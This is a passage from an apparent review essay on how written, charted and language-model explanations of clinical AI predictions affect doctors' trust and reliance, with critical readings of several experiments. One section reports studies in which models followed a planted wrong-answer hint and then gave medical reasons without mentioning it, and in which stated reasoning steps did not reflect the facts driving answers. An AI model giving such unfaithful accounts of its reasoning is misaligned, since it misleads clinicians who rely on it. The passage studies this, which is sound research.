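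This comparison didn't isolate the effect of wording either, because text can convey more than a heat map. A heat map shows roughly where the model found its evidence, while a sentence can give a finding's location, size and severity, how certain it is and what else it might be. Kayser and colleagues point out that the text could therefore contain both more correct information and more errors.

The participants' opinions of the displays are harder to explain by the quality of the content. The radiologists generally rated the heat maps as more accurate than the text. Yet participants on average ranked the system with text first and the one with heat maps last, below the system with no explanation. They also guessed that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice from the same classifier. Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive or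 human-sounding language may have led people to prefer the text. That's possible, but people may also have liked the text for its specificity, which is part of the content.

Participants caught more of the wrong advice when they saw both text and a heat map than when they saw text alone. This suggests that the text didn't persuade people purely by sounding human, because adding a map would then have made little difference. The map may have given them something to check the text against. If a sentence describes a shadow at the bottom of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, a doctor has a reason to doubt the system. Participants' ratings offer some support for this explanation. When they correctly rejected the advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less accurate the maps were, but their ratings of text didn't show this pattern.

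### How much of the effect is wording?

Of these studies, only the one by Rago and colleagues gave people the same scores in both forms. Among members of the public, putting the scores into words raised self-rated understanding by about one point in ten. Among medical students, the nearest group to clinicians, the estimated effect was close to zero, and text had no significant effect on either group's trust. Nobody in that study made a medical decision, and self-ratings are a poor substitute for one. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

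Text had clearer effects on decisions in the experiments with the 63 clinicians and with the chest X-rays, but in both it also included information that the charts or heat maps lacked. Most of the apparent effect of text on clinicians is therefore probably due to this extra information. This conclusion is tentative because there were few medical students and the estimate for them was imprecise.

A better experiment would include placebo text, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this for written explanations of electricity forecasts. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, so the results may not hold for people. In one test, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting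 model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had text describing the same information, a difference well within chance. Across the experiments, text made the judges more confident but not more accurate. From the placebo results, Lukassen and colleagues concluded that the presence of text caused this, whatever its content. They also cite research in which human users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

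Researchers could run the same kind of test with clinicians by giving every group the same SHAP chart and the same advice, some of it wrong:

| Added to the chart | What a comparison with the chart alone would measure |
|---|---|
| Placebo text | The effect of having any text |
| The scores restated in sentences | The effect of text and wording together |
| The restated scores and a medical interpretation | The effect of text, wording and medical reasons together |

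If the placebo made doctors follow wrong advice more often, the extra agreement could not be due to anything they had learned from the text.

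## Do rationales from language models help clinicians find errors or lead them to defer?

Unlike a template, which can produce only the sentences that somebody planned, a language model can write a plausible medical reason for almost any prediction, including a wrong one. A doctor might find the error by checking those reasons, or she might assume the prediction is correct because the reasons are well written.

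### Two ways to produce a rationale

One way to produce a rationale uses two programs. On the invented ward, the risk model estimates the patient's risk at 30%. The software then sends that number to a language model to explain, along with the patient's readings and perhaps her attribution scores. The language model took no part in the calculation. If it receives only the readings and the 30%, it can describe what usually worries doctors about such a patient, but the risk model may have used something else. If it also receives the scores, it can report them, but it can just as easily leave some out or add a medical explanation that they don't support. In the intensive-care study, a language model's accounts matched the attributions only modestly.

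Alternatively, a single language model makes the prediction and writes the reasons. When asked to go step by step, it writes a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A language model generates text one small piece at a time and calculates each piece from all the text before it, so the steps can affect the answer. Developers use this technique largely because it tends to make answers more accurate.

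The steps don't have to affect the answer, though. The model still has the whole question as input when it generates the answer, so it may get the answer directly from the question and would then have given the same one after quite different steps. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have produced the answer. Users also may not see the original steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products show a summary instead, sometimes from a smaller model.

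### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

Researchers can't read a language model's real reasons off its internal calculations, but they can change the question and see what happens. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam:

1. The model answers a question and lists up to five steps, each with a phrase copied from the question.
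2. The researchers black out one of those phrases and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, they count that step as one that mattered.

One study tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, and found that only about 10% of the reasoning steps mattered. In a small preprint, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) removed the clinical concepts that six other models had cited for their answers to 150 questions, and the answer changed 23.3% of the time.

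A good doctor would do badly on this test too. If someone hid the lactate result of the woman with pneumonia, her doctor would still call her high-risk because of her oxygen and her breathing, even if lactate had been part of the original reasoning. Exam questions also often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one changes little. Questions with more clues are also easier to get right, which may explain why the cited concepts in Bolla and colleagues' data mattered less for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reached right answers by shortcuts and justified them afterwards. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

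Their other test is harder to explain away because it adds an influence instead of removing one. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the end of the question when B was wrong. The models were right 86% to 92% of the time without hints, but with the wrong hint they chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half. Someone reading the explanations would usually have found medical reasons for an answer produced by the hint.

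No doctor would type that hint, but she might well type "I think this is a blood clot in the lung, do you agree?" The result suggests that she could get her own suspicion back with medical reasons attached, and mistake it for a second opinion. (The models weren't suggestible in every way. When the correct answer was always option B in the examples they saw first, they showed almost no tendency to pick B afterwards.)

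Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the medical facts in questions and checked whether the reasoning steps changed too. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still discussed the acute illness and recommended the same drug. Of the changes to a patient's age or sex, the severity of an illness, or whether a finding was present, 72.9% neither changed the answer nor appeared in the steps.

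Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer isn't in itself a failure. It is worrying, though, that the steps didn't reflect the new fact, because a doctor would read them as a record of the information the model had used. The models whose steps Xu and colleagues could read were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the rate ranged from 26% to 96% between them, so the average is not a reliable guide to the largest current systems.

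Given these tests, a doctor can check a rationale against the patient but not against the model. If the rationale mentions a rising oxygen need but the chart shows the same flow since breakfast, she has found an error in the rationale. She still doesn't know whether the 30% risk estimate is wrong, because the risk model may never have used the oxygen trend. An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it points her to something worth checking.

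### How wording could lend authority

A language model can write the same prediction up in ways that make it sound more or less like the judgement of a colleague:

| Feature of the wording | Example | What a doctor might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connective | "Her risk is high because her oxygen need is rising." | The rising need is what endangers her |
| Medical vocabulary | "Evolving respiratory failure secondary to pneumonia" | Someone with medical training has made a diagnosis |
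| First-person steps | "I first considered sepsis, then ruled it out." | Something has weighed the alternatives |

Doctors write "secondary to" to mean "caused by", so the second example also makes a causal claim. None of the three examples gives the doctor a measurement she didn't already have. Fluent writing may also remove a warning sign. When a tired junior doctor is unsure of a diagnosis, the note often has gaps and second thoughts, whereas a language model can write a wrong explanation as smoothly as a right one.

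Lack and colleagues build this kind of observation into an argument about deference. Text that goes through steps in the first person invites people to treat the software as something that thinks. They argue that this isn't enough to make anyone defer, because people think too, and we wouldn't rely on most of them to calculate a drug dose. A user also has to believe that the system is better than she is at the task. AI already has that reputation, partly from the old idea that machines are precise and objective, and partly from headlines about software outperforming doctors (many of which rest on poorly designed studies). A doctor who treats the system as something that thinks, and believes it is better than she is, may let its reasons replace her own. Lange criticises this replacement view, which Lack and colleagues offer as a description of how people behave.

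The paper by Lack and colleagues reports no experiment. Its section on clinics draws on other studies, including a dermatology experiment in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. The most striking evidence comes from an earlier study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't", a clear case of perceived authority. But that remark was about explanations of AI output in general, and Lack and colleagues apply it to chains of thought by analogy.

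The paper concludes that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for reasons, but an analogy is weak support for such a strong recommendation. It argues more convincingly that faithfulness wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfectly faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer might still persuade the doctor. The paper also doesn't establish that causal or medical wording is to blame, because it doesn't compare the same facts with and without that wording.

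### An experiment with 101 radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion from experimental data. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since superseded.

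| Group | Radiologists | Average length of advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 24 | – | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Differential list | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of five) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step text | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points |

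The plain answer was one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential list gave five diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step text gave one diagnosis with detailed reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step text were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3).

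In the published example, a 59-year-old woman has a painful eye that has been blind for years, a mass behind it and more masses in her liver. The step-by-step text opens with the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then gives reasons for it. So the visible steps can't have produced the diagnosis, although the paper calls the format chain of thought. One reason appears under the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The case description mentions that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but includes no laboratory result. A radiologist skimming the headings could easily believe that there was one.

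Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the model's reasons helped physicians find and correct its errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of them work, gave a similar account in its announcement of the study and added that short answers and lists without elaboration "can foster misplaced confidence" in the AI's suggestions.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

If the radiologists had used the reasons to find errors, those with step-by-step text should have rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those with the plain answer. The researchers recorded how often each group gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (its first diagnosis, for the list), and separately judged whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right:

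| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Agreement with plain answer | Agreement with list | Agreement with step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the plain answer 30.6% of the time and the step-by-step text 30.4% of the time. The step-by-step text had three times as many words of reasoning, but radiologists caught the error about as often. These figures don't support LMU Klinikum's warning about short answers.

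The table also implies that better performance on the model's mistakes can account for roughly 2 points at most of the 7.2-point advantage. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists agreed with it in at least 90.8% of those, so correct agreement contributed at least 0.908 × 80 = 72.6 points to that group's accuracy. The plain answer was right in 75% of cases, and radiologists agreed with it in at most 90.1% of those, so correct agreement contributed at most 0.901 × 75 = 67.6 points. At least 5 of the 7.2 points therefore came from cases in which the model was right.

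Some of those 5 points came from better advice. The difference between 80% and 75% is one patient in 20. If nobody with the plain answer diagnosed that patient correctly, and 90% would have with the right advice, that case accounts for 4.5 points. It accounts for less if some of them were right anyway.

The rest came from radiologists following right diagnoses more often, but the second row of the table casts some doubt on the idea that they were checking the reasons. They agreed with right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). According to the paper, the correctness of the explanation had limited impact. The two rows involve different patients, so the flawed explanations may have accompanied easier diagnoses. Still, if the radiologists had been checking the reasons, they should have agreed less often when the explanation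 was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues anticipated the objection about better advice. They ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case, and the step-by-step text kept its advantage over the plain answer, with a coefficient of 0.504 (95% confidence interval 0.094 to 0.914). It multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.65, which would raise 80% accuracy to 87%. The adjustment makes it less likely that the whole effect came from one lucky case. But the coefficient is an average over right and wrong advice, so it can't show that the radiologists became better at telling them apart.

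They also compared the groups only on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step text, 89.6% with the plain answer, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% with no support, and step-by-step text had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues correctly reply that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom the support made most difference. The comparison is also very small, since the percentages and group sizes fit eight patients. GPT-4 was probably right about all eight, because radiologists with the list usually followed its mistakes and would be unlikely to have reached 95.8% otherwise. The comparison therefore can't settle whether reasons help doctors find errors.

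Other adjustments weaken the result further. With controls for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the paper reports an advantage over the plain answer of 7.0 points, which is no longer significant. However, it prints the same figure and interval for a different comparison, so one of them may be an error. With controls for decision time and the length of the advice and the answers, the advantage was 2.5 points. I wouldn't put much weight on that second adjustment, because the formats differ partly in length. Still, each group had only 23 or 24 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones could raise its average.

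GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists. Anyone in the step-by-step group who had copied its diagnosis all 20 times would have scored 80% and beaten the group's average. When a system is more accurate than its users, deferring to it raises their accuracy. Step-by-step text may have made the advice more convincing, and most of the advice was good. This is less worrying than Kayser and colleagues' finding that, with chest X-rays, text increased agreement with wrong advice too. The experiment provides no evidence that step-by-step reasons make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice than a bare answer does, and little evidence that they help doctors catch mistakes.

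### Why the list did so badly

When the first diagnosis on the differential list was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time, and in 80.0% of cases where the explanation was also wrong. This is surprising because doctors use differential lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the reader stops considering anything else. But the right diagnosis was first on the list for 13 patients and second for three of the other seven, so failing to look beyond the list can't fully explain why radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis.

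They also suggest that the list lacked explicit reasoning, but it included a justification for every item and was longer than the step-by-step text. In the published example, the first diagnosis is labelled "Best Fit", and each of the others comes with an argument against it. A radiologist who reads four alternatives and sees a reason to dismiss each one may feel that they have already been compared. This is only a guess. The list was also wrong about more patients than the other formats were, and some of those patients may have been unusually hard to diagnose. But if the guess is right, reasons can encourage deference by giving clinicians grounds to dismiss the alternatives, even without an especially persuasive case for the diagnosis itself.

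### Asking a chat assistant instead of reading a dashboard

A language model can also help a clinician find an explanation without writing it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a chat assistant with an ordinary dashboard of charts and sliders. Both used the same model, a small decision tree that predicts heart disease, and offered the same SHAP scores, counterfactuals and tests of hypothetical changes. In the chat version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite identified the user's request and wrote a sentence describing what it would do next. The software displayed the results through fixed templates and never sent them to Gemini, so the study doesn't test rationales written by a language model. This design keeps patients' data away from an outside company and prevents the language model from misreporting a score.

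Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of dishonest AI use or of taking part improperly for the money. The remaining five were a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and three master's students in physiotherapy or public health. This sample is far too small to measure an effect, and the researchers don't claim to have measured one.

The assistant did help participants distinguish the feature that mattered most for one patient from the one that mattered most across all patients. Four of the five correctly identified the feature that had contributed most to a patient's prediction when they used the assistant. With the dashboard, and a different patient, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts were next to each other. Median ratings out of five were two points higher for the assistant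 on ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding, but the same for trust. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two, and one thought a dashboard suited a professional setting better because it demonstrates the user's expertise, which suggests that charts can also convey authority.

When asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite". The predictions came from a decision tree that was correct for about 80% of its test patients. The mistake is understandable because Gemini was the only part of the system that had written anything to participants. But a clinician who makes it may judge a prediction by what she has heard about Gemini rather than by the tree's accuracy.

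## Which formats do clinicians say they understand and trust?

Clinicians who compare explanation formats side by side usually say they prefer feature attributions. They find bar charts quick to read, and many say the top features are the ones they would have picked themselves. But the margins are often small, and the format clinicians prefer isn't always the one they say increases their trust.

### Three explanations of the same prediction

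The 39 nurses and physicians who saw the oxygen counterfactual in the study by Brown and colleagues, a preprint from July 2026, also saw two other kinds of explanation. They worked through five patients, all of whom the model had flagged as high-risk. For each patient they saw three explanations in random order:

- An attribution plotted the patient's readings over time, with red bars for how much each reading contributed to the estimate. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, a method that moves every reading in small steps from a baseline value to the patient's value and credits each one with its share of the resulting change. The baseline was the median of 100 randomly chosen past patients.
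- A counterfactual plotted the patient's readings in the same way, with dotted lines for the replacements, as in the oxygen example.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough for the high-risk prediction, so that changing any other reading would be unlikely to alter it. One rule required lactate above 1.4, supplied oxygen above 21%, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, each at a particular time. (Any extra oxygen at all would meet the second condition.)

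After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with three statements, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The averages were:

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
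| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions scored highest on all three statements. Their leads were significant after adjustment for participants' roles, the order of the explanations and several other factors, but small, at about 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Every average in the table lies between "I'm neutral about it" and "I agree somewhat".

At the end, participants rated each format in general. Attributions still scored highest on trust, at 0.74, against 0.46 for counterfactuals and 0.41 for rules, but the differences narrowly missed significance. For understanding, rules (0.82) now scored almost as high as attributions (0.85), while counterfactuals scored 0.55, but these differences weren't significant either. This round had less power to detect a difference because it collected one rating per person for each format instead of five.

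None of the study's cases involved a wrong prediction. The researchers took five patients from the top 5% for risk, altered some of their readings to raise the risk further, and had an expert clinician check that the results looked realistic and high-risk. Extra trust was therefore reasonable in every case, and the study can't show whether attributions would have increased trust in a false alarm just as much. It also included no similar past cases or written rationales, so it doesn't support a ranking of all four formats.

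### Changes to the top five features

Participants also did a task that comes closer to measuring their beliefs about the patient. Before seeing any explanation, they looked at a table of the patient's readings and ranked the five features they thought best indicated high risk. They could change the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed the position of 0.81 features after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. They moved significantly more features after attributions than after either of the other formats.

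The list had five places and the average numbers of changes were below one, so most explanations probably led to no change. Participants also made fewer changes after the first patient, and fewer after explanations that came later for each patient.

The task is a closer proxy for perceived causality than the trust ratings, because participants assess the patient, not the software, and it records a change straight after the explanation. But they ranked features that *indicate* risk, and a feature can indicate risk without causing it. A clinician might move supplied oxygen up the list because patients on a lot of it tend to be very ill, while knowing that it is keeping them alive. The count would rise by the same amount if she moved it up because the chart had led her to believe that oxygen was harming them.

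The count also ignores direction. A nurse who drops a feature because the explanation made it seem implausible adds as much to the count as one who adopts the model's top-ranked feature. Because all participants knew the model had flagged the patient, some may have ranked features by how much they thought each had affected the score.

Attributions may have led on this task because they showed more items. Each attribution chart displayed the five highest-scoring features, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient. The charts averaged 5.6 features, against 3.8 features in a counterfactual and 3.8 conditions in a rule. Showing more features gives a reader more chances to find one she had overlooked. Dividing the average number of changes by the number of items shown is a crude adjustment, but it removes the lead, giving about 0.14 for attributions,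 0.14 for counterfactuals and 0.18 for rules.

The task also suited attributions because participants had to list five features in order of importance. An attribution chart shows at least five features with a measure of each one's importance, while a counterfactual shows which readings to replace but doesn't rank them.

### Why other studies found different favourites

Four other studies asked clinicians to compare formats, each with a different task. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), doctors judged whether Covid patients needed a hospital bed, with help from models developed by the Italian ALFABETO project. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* interviewed cardiovascular staff about one patient whose heart failure might soon get worse. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) used a simple invented example in interviews with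 clinicians from several specialties. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed clinicians about a model that uses the notes from a patient's admission to intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital.

| Study | Participants | Model | Formats | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 Italian doctors | Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, and a separate Bayesian network | SHAP, a small decision tree, the Bayesian network itself | SHAP |
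| *Prescribing a dose of transparency* | 15 German cardiovascular staff, including 12 cardiologists | Random forest | SHAP chart, table of counterfactuals, rule | SHAP, which 12 ranked first |
| Röber and colleagues | 11 Dutch clinicians | Invented example | SHAP chart, counterfactuals, a model made of rules | SHAP |
| Hou and Wang | 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses | UmlsBERT, an older language model | Two kinds of highlighting, similar patients, rationales from GPT-4 | Rationales, which 15 preferred |

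The first three results agree with Brown and colleagues', but much of the agreement could come from how the researchers displayed each format. In the German interviews, participants saw the SHAP scores as a coloured bar chart, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the rule as a few lines of text. Seven participants complained that the table took too long to read. One cardiologist said that "visualization beats text" in everyday practice, which is a reason to prefer a chart regardless of what it contains.

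Brown and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison between attributions and counterfactuals, because they plotted both as lines over time. Attributions led by only 0.17 points on trust after adjustment. The German participants ranked SHAP far ahead, with an average rank of 1.26 against 2.20 for counterfactuals and 2.53 for the rule. Ranks and ratings aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this difference between the studies if the German participants' preference was partly for bar charts.

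Familiarity may matter too. Two of the Dutch interviewees said they already knew feature scores and might be biased towards them. Clinicians regularly read bar charts, but probably few had seen a table of hypothetical patients.

Rationales beat attributions in Hou and Wang's survey, which looks like an exception, but the attributions there were highlighted words rather than a bar chart. One version used LIME, a method that removes or alters words in the notes, records how the prediction changes, and highlights the words that made the most difference. The other highlighted words according to attention weights, numbers inside the model that affect how much it draws on each word. Fifteen participants preferred the rationales, twelve preferred LIME, and nobody ranked the attention highlights first. Those highlights often fell on words such as "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that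 the highlights had little to do with the outcome.

Both sets of highlights are feature attributions, but one nearly came first and the other came last for clarity and reasonableness, so an explanation's content mattered as well as its format.

The type of data may also have helped the rationales. A bar chart condenses seven blood tests into a picture, but highlighting a long admission note doesn't shorten it, whereas a short list of reasons summarises it. Some participants still preferred highlights for urgent work, and one said, "Highlight saves time and we need that."

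The preference for rationales is less likely to be due to most participants being nurses, because Brown and colleagues found no significant effect of role on trust or understanding. However, physicians rated explanations as more important after using them (1.89, up from 1.50), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to work through a diagnosis or treatment plan, whereas nurses more often follow a set protocol that an explanation wouldn't change.

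The popularity of the rationales is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to be faithful to how a model reached its prediction. GPT-4 received the patient's notes and the predicted outcome, and wrote three reasons for that outcome and three against it. It had no information about how UmlsBERT had made the prediction, so its reasons could only be medically plausible guesses. No participant rated the rationales as unreasonable or hard to understand. The attention highlights were the only explanation taken from UmlsBERT itself, and participants found them the least reasonable.

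### Explanations that match what clinicians already believe

The interviews suggest that clinicians approve of an explanation partly because it matches their own reasoning. Ten of the 15 German participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their reasoning, compared with eight for the counterfactuals and four for the rule. The participants ranked the formats in the same order overall. In the American survey, 14 participants said that the LIME highlights matched their thinking. Even the unpopular attention highlights won some approval for this reason. One participant liked seeing "cardiac" and "received CPR" picked out "because my brain thinks those are important too".

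This is a sensible first check, and it would catch a model that based a brain cancer diagnosis on an eyeball. But passing it is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because a model can use all the usual features and still be wrong about a patient. A doctor who sees an explanation that matches her suspicions may also stop looking for other possibilities. Röber and colleagues warn that simple explanations may increase confirmation bias when they fit what the user expects.

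Most of the Dutch clinicians liked feature scores because they could read them at a glance, but one found it "not believable" that a complex decision could be reduced to a few bars. The same clinician found a rule-based model more believable because its whole decision process is visible. Röber and colleagues think experienced users may dismiss simple charts for this reason.

Clinicians don't necessarily approve of an explanation that matches their beliefs, either. The rule in the German interviews used just two laboratory values, and ten participants thought they learned little or nothing new from it. "I already knew that. I don't need the AI to restate it," said an internist. The SHAP chart also confirmed what participants expected, but it covered more of the patient's results. Participants seem to have wanted an explanation that matched their view on the main point and gave them something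 more to consider.

Some clinicians who agreed with the explanation also made a causal claim. The cardiologist who had said anyone would guess NT-proBNP, the heart-strain marker, as the top feature also approved of the counterfactuals. The cardiologist called NT-proBNP "the key driver of decompensation risk" (the risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure), so it made sense that lowering it would lower the risk. Taken literally, this treats a marker as a cause, but the quotation is translated from German, and "driver" may have been a loose way of saying "best predictor". The internist objected to the same explanation, saying that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly.

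Six participants thought the counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment. One said the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". But another cardiologist warned that someone might order a blood transfusion to raise a patient's haemoglobin because the table associated higher haemoglobin with lower risk. Röber and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactuals in general.

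Four of the German participants read the SHAP chart this way too, drawing treatment ideas from it. One of them would have used it to decide doses and would have investigated the patient for anaemia or iron deficiency. Checking for iron deficiency is a reasonable response to a low haemoglobin result whether or not the low haemoglobin caused the heart failure to worsen, so the comment doesn't show that the participant misread the chart as causal. The interviewers asked whether each explanation was useful for patient care, not what was causing the patient's condition.

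### Liking a format, trusting it and understanding it

The German participants clearly preferred SHAP, but similar numbers commented positively on trust for SHAP (11) and for the counterfactuals (12). Some may have valued the counterfactuals for difficult cases but found them too slow for daily use.

In Hou and Wang's survey, the gap was wider for explanations that showed similar past patients. Participants ranked these lowest for use in a real clinic, yet many more said that similar patients or rationales increased their trust than said so about either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang suggest that past cases serve as evidence, as a doctor's own experience does. But the software showed only three patients, all with the outcome that the model had predicted, so some of the trust may have come from leaving out patients with a different outcome. In research that Röber and colleagues cite, ten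 clinicians found examples less helpful than other explanations, partly because examples depend on how the software defines similarity.

Clinicians can also be wrong about how well they understand an explanation. In the German interviews, six of the 15 participants at first misread the table's three hypothetical versions of the patient as readings taken over time. This mistake could have led them to think that the patient was already improving. Twelve participants made positive comments about how the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, but this was after the interviewers had explained how to read them, and a doctor using the system alone would have nobody to correct a misreading.

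*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found positive effects on understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it. Most such studies used ratings, structured tasks or standard questionnaires. In one study in the review, clinicians' comprehension varied considerably between six types of output and often differed from their own assessment of it. The medical students who rated their understanding of SHAP scores highly but could not define them also misjudged their comprehension.

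Clinicians can also give high ratings while often agreeing with wrong predictions. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, each doctor saw five correct and five incorrect predictions, and knew that some were incorrect. They agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, or 86 of the 100 assessed. At most 50 of those agreements could have been with correct predictions, so the doctors agreed with at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones.

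This figure may overstate the problem. A prediction counted as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and a doctor might reasonably disagree with that decision. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, so that early mistakes wouldn't turn the doctors against the explanations. This may have made the doctors more willing to agree with the incorrect ones. Since every assessment came with all three explanations, we can't tell from the figure which format, if any, was responsible.

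Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared four kinds of explanation: local explanations of a single prediction, similar cases, counterfactuals, and global explanations of how the model works. The clinicians in the study saw both correct and incorrect recommendations. They found some kinds of explanation easier to understand than others, but Naiseh and colleagues concluded that any kind could lead to overreliance. Some clinicians also worried about the extra work and wanted more guidance on how to read the explanations.

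Individual clinicians also disagree a good deal, which averages don't show. Bergomi and colleagues asked two doctors with similar experience, one from emergency medicine and one from infectious diseases, to rate each patient's explanations. None of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement about how understandable or useful any of the formats was. In the German study, the rule came last overall, but two participants ranked it first.

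### What clinicians want besides the four formats

Clinicians may prefer one format from a list even if none of them contains what they most want to know. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) studied which information clinicians wanted. Six experienced Dutch paediatricians read about an invented seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), imagined that a decision support system had suggested a diagnosis, and rated how important it would be to get each of 20 pieces of information from the system. There was no working AI model behind the suggestion.

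Seven pieces of information received the top rating from most of the paediatricians and the next highest from the rest, whether the system agreed with their diagnosis or not:

- the patient information behind the diagnosis
- the evidence for it
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- how certain the system was
- what further information would make it more certain
- how well the system had performed on similar cases

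A feature attribution can supply the first three, but not the system's certainty or its past performance. A counterfactual or a list of similar patients doesn't normally include those two either. The paediatricians gave lower ratings to a typical case of the condition and to the diagnosis the system would have made if one feature had been different. Each had a median of 3 out of 5 or less in at least one of the two situations. But each of the 20 items got the top rating from at least one paediatrician, and six people are too few to settle which items a system could leave out.

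The clinicians all expected to need less explanation once they knew the system. They thought the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the system's certainty, would probably stay important, but that similar cases would matter less. They were predicting their own behaviour with software that didn't exist, so these predictions need testing in a clinic.

Some clinicians in later studies also wanted more than an explanation of a single prediction. About half of the Dutch clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked. One participant in the American survey thought confidence levels would make GPT-4's rationales much more trustworthy.

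In the study by Brown and colleagues, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type of explanation together. Fifteen of them wanted counterfactuals included, and the same number wanted attributions, even though most of the written comments about counterfactuals were negative. But 30 of the 39 wanted attribution charts to show only the few most important features. Eight of the German participants also favoured a combination, and one cardiologist suggested showing the SHAP chart by default, with the counterfactuals a click away for cases that needed more thought.

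## Does the format change whether clinicians follow right and wrong recommendations?

Clinicians' ratings of an explanation don't show what they will do when the recommendation is wrong. An experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 assigned explanation formats at random and included some wrong recommendations. It reported that members of the public became less accurate when the AI was wrong, particularly if they saw a written explanation, while physicians did not. The result for the public is fairly convincing, but the result for physicians is much weaker because they had very little accuracy to lose.

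### One prediction, four displays

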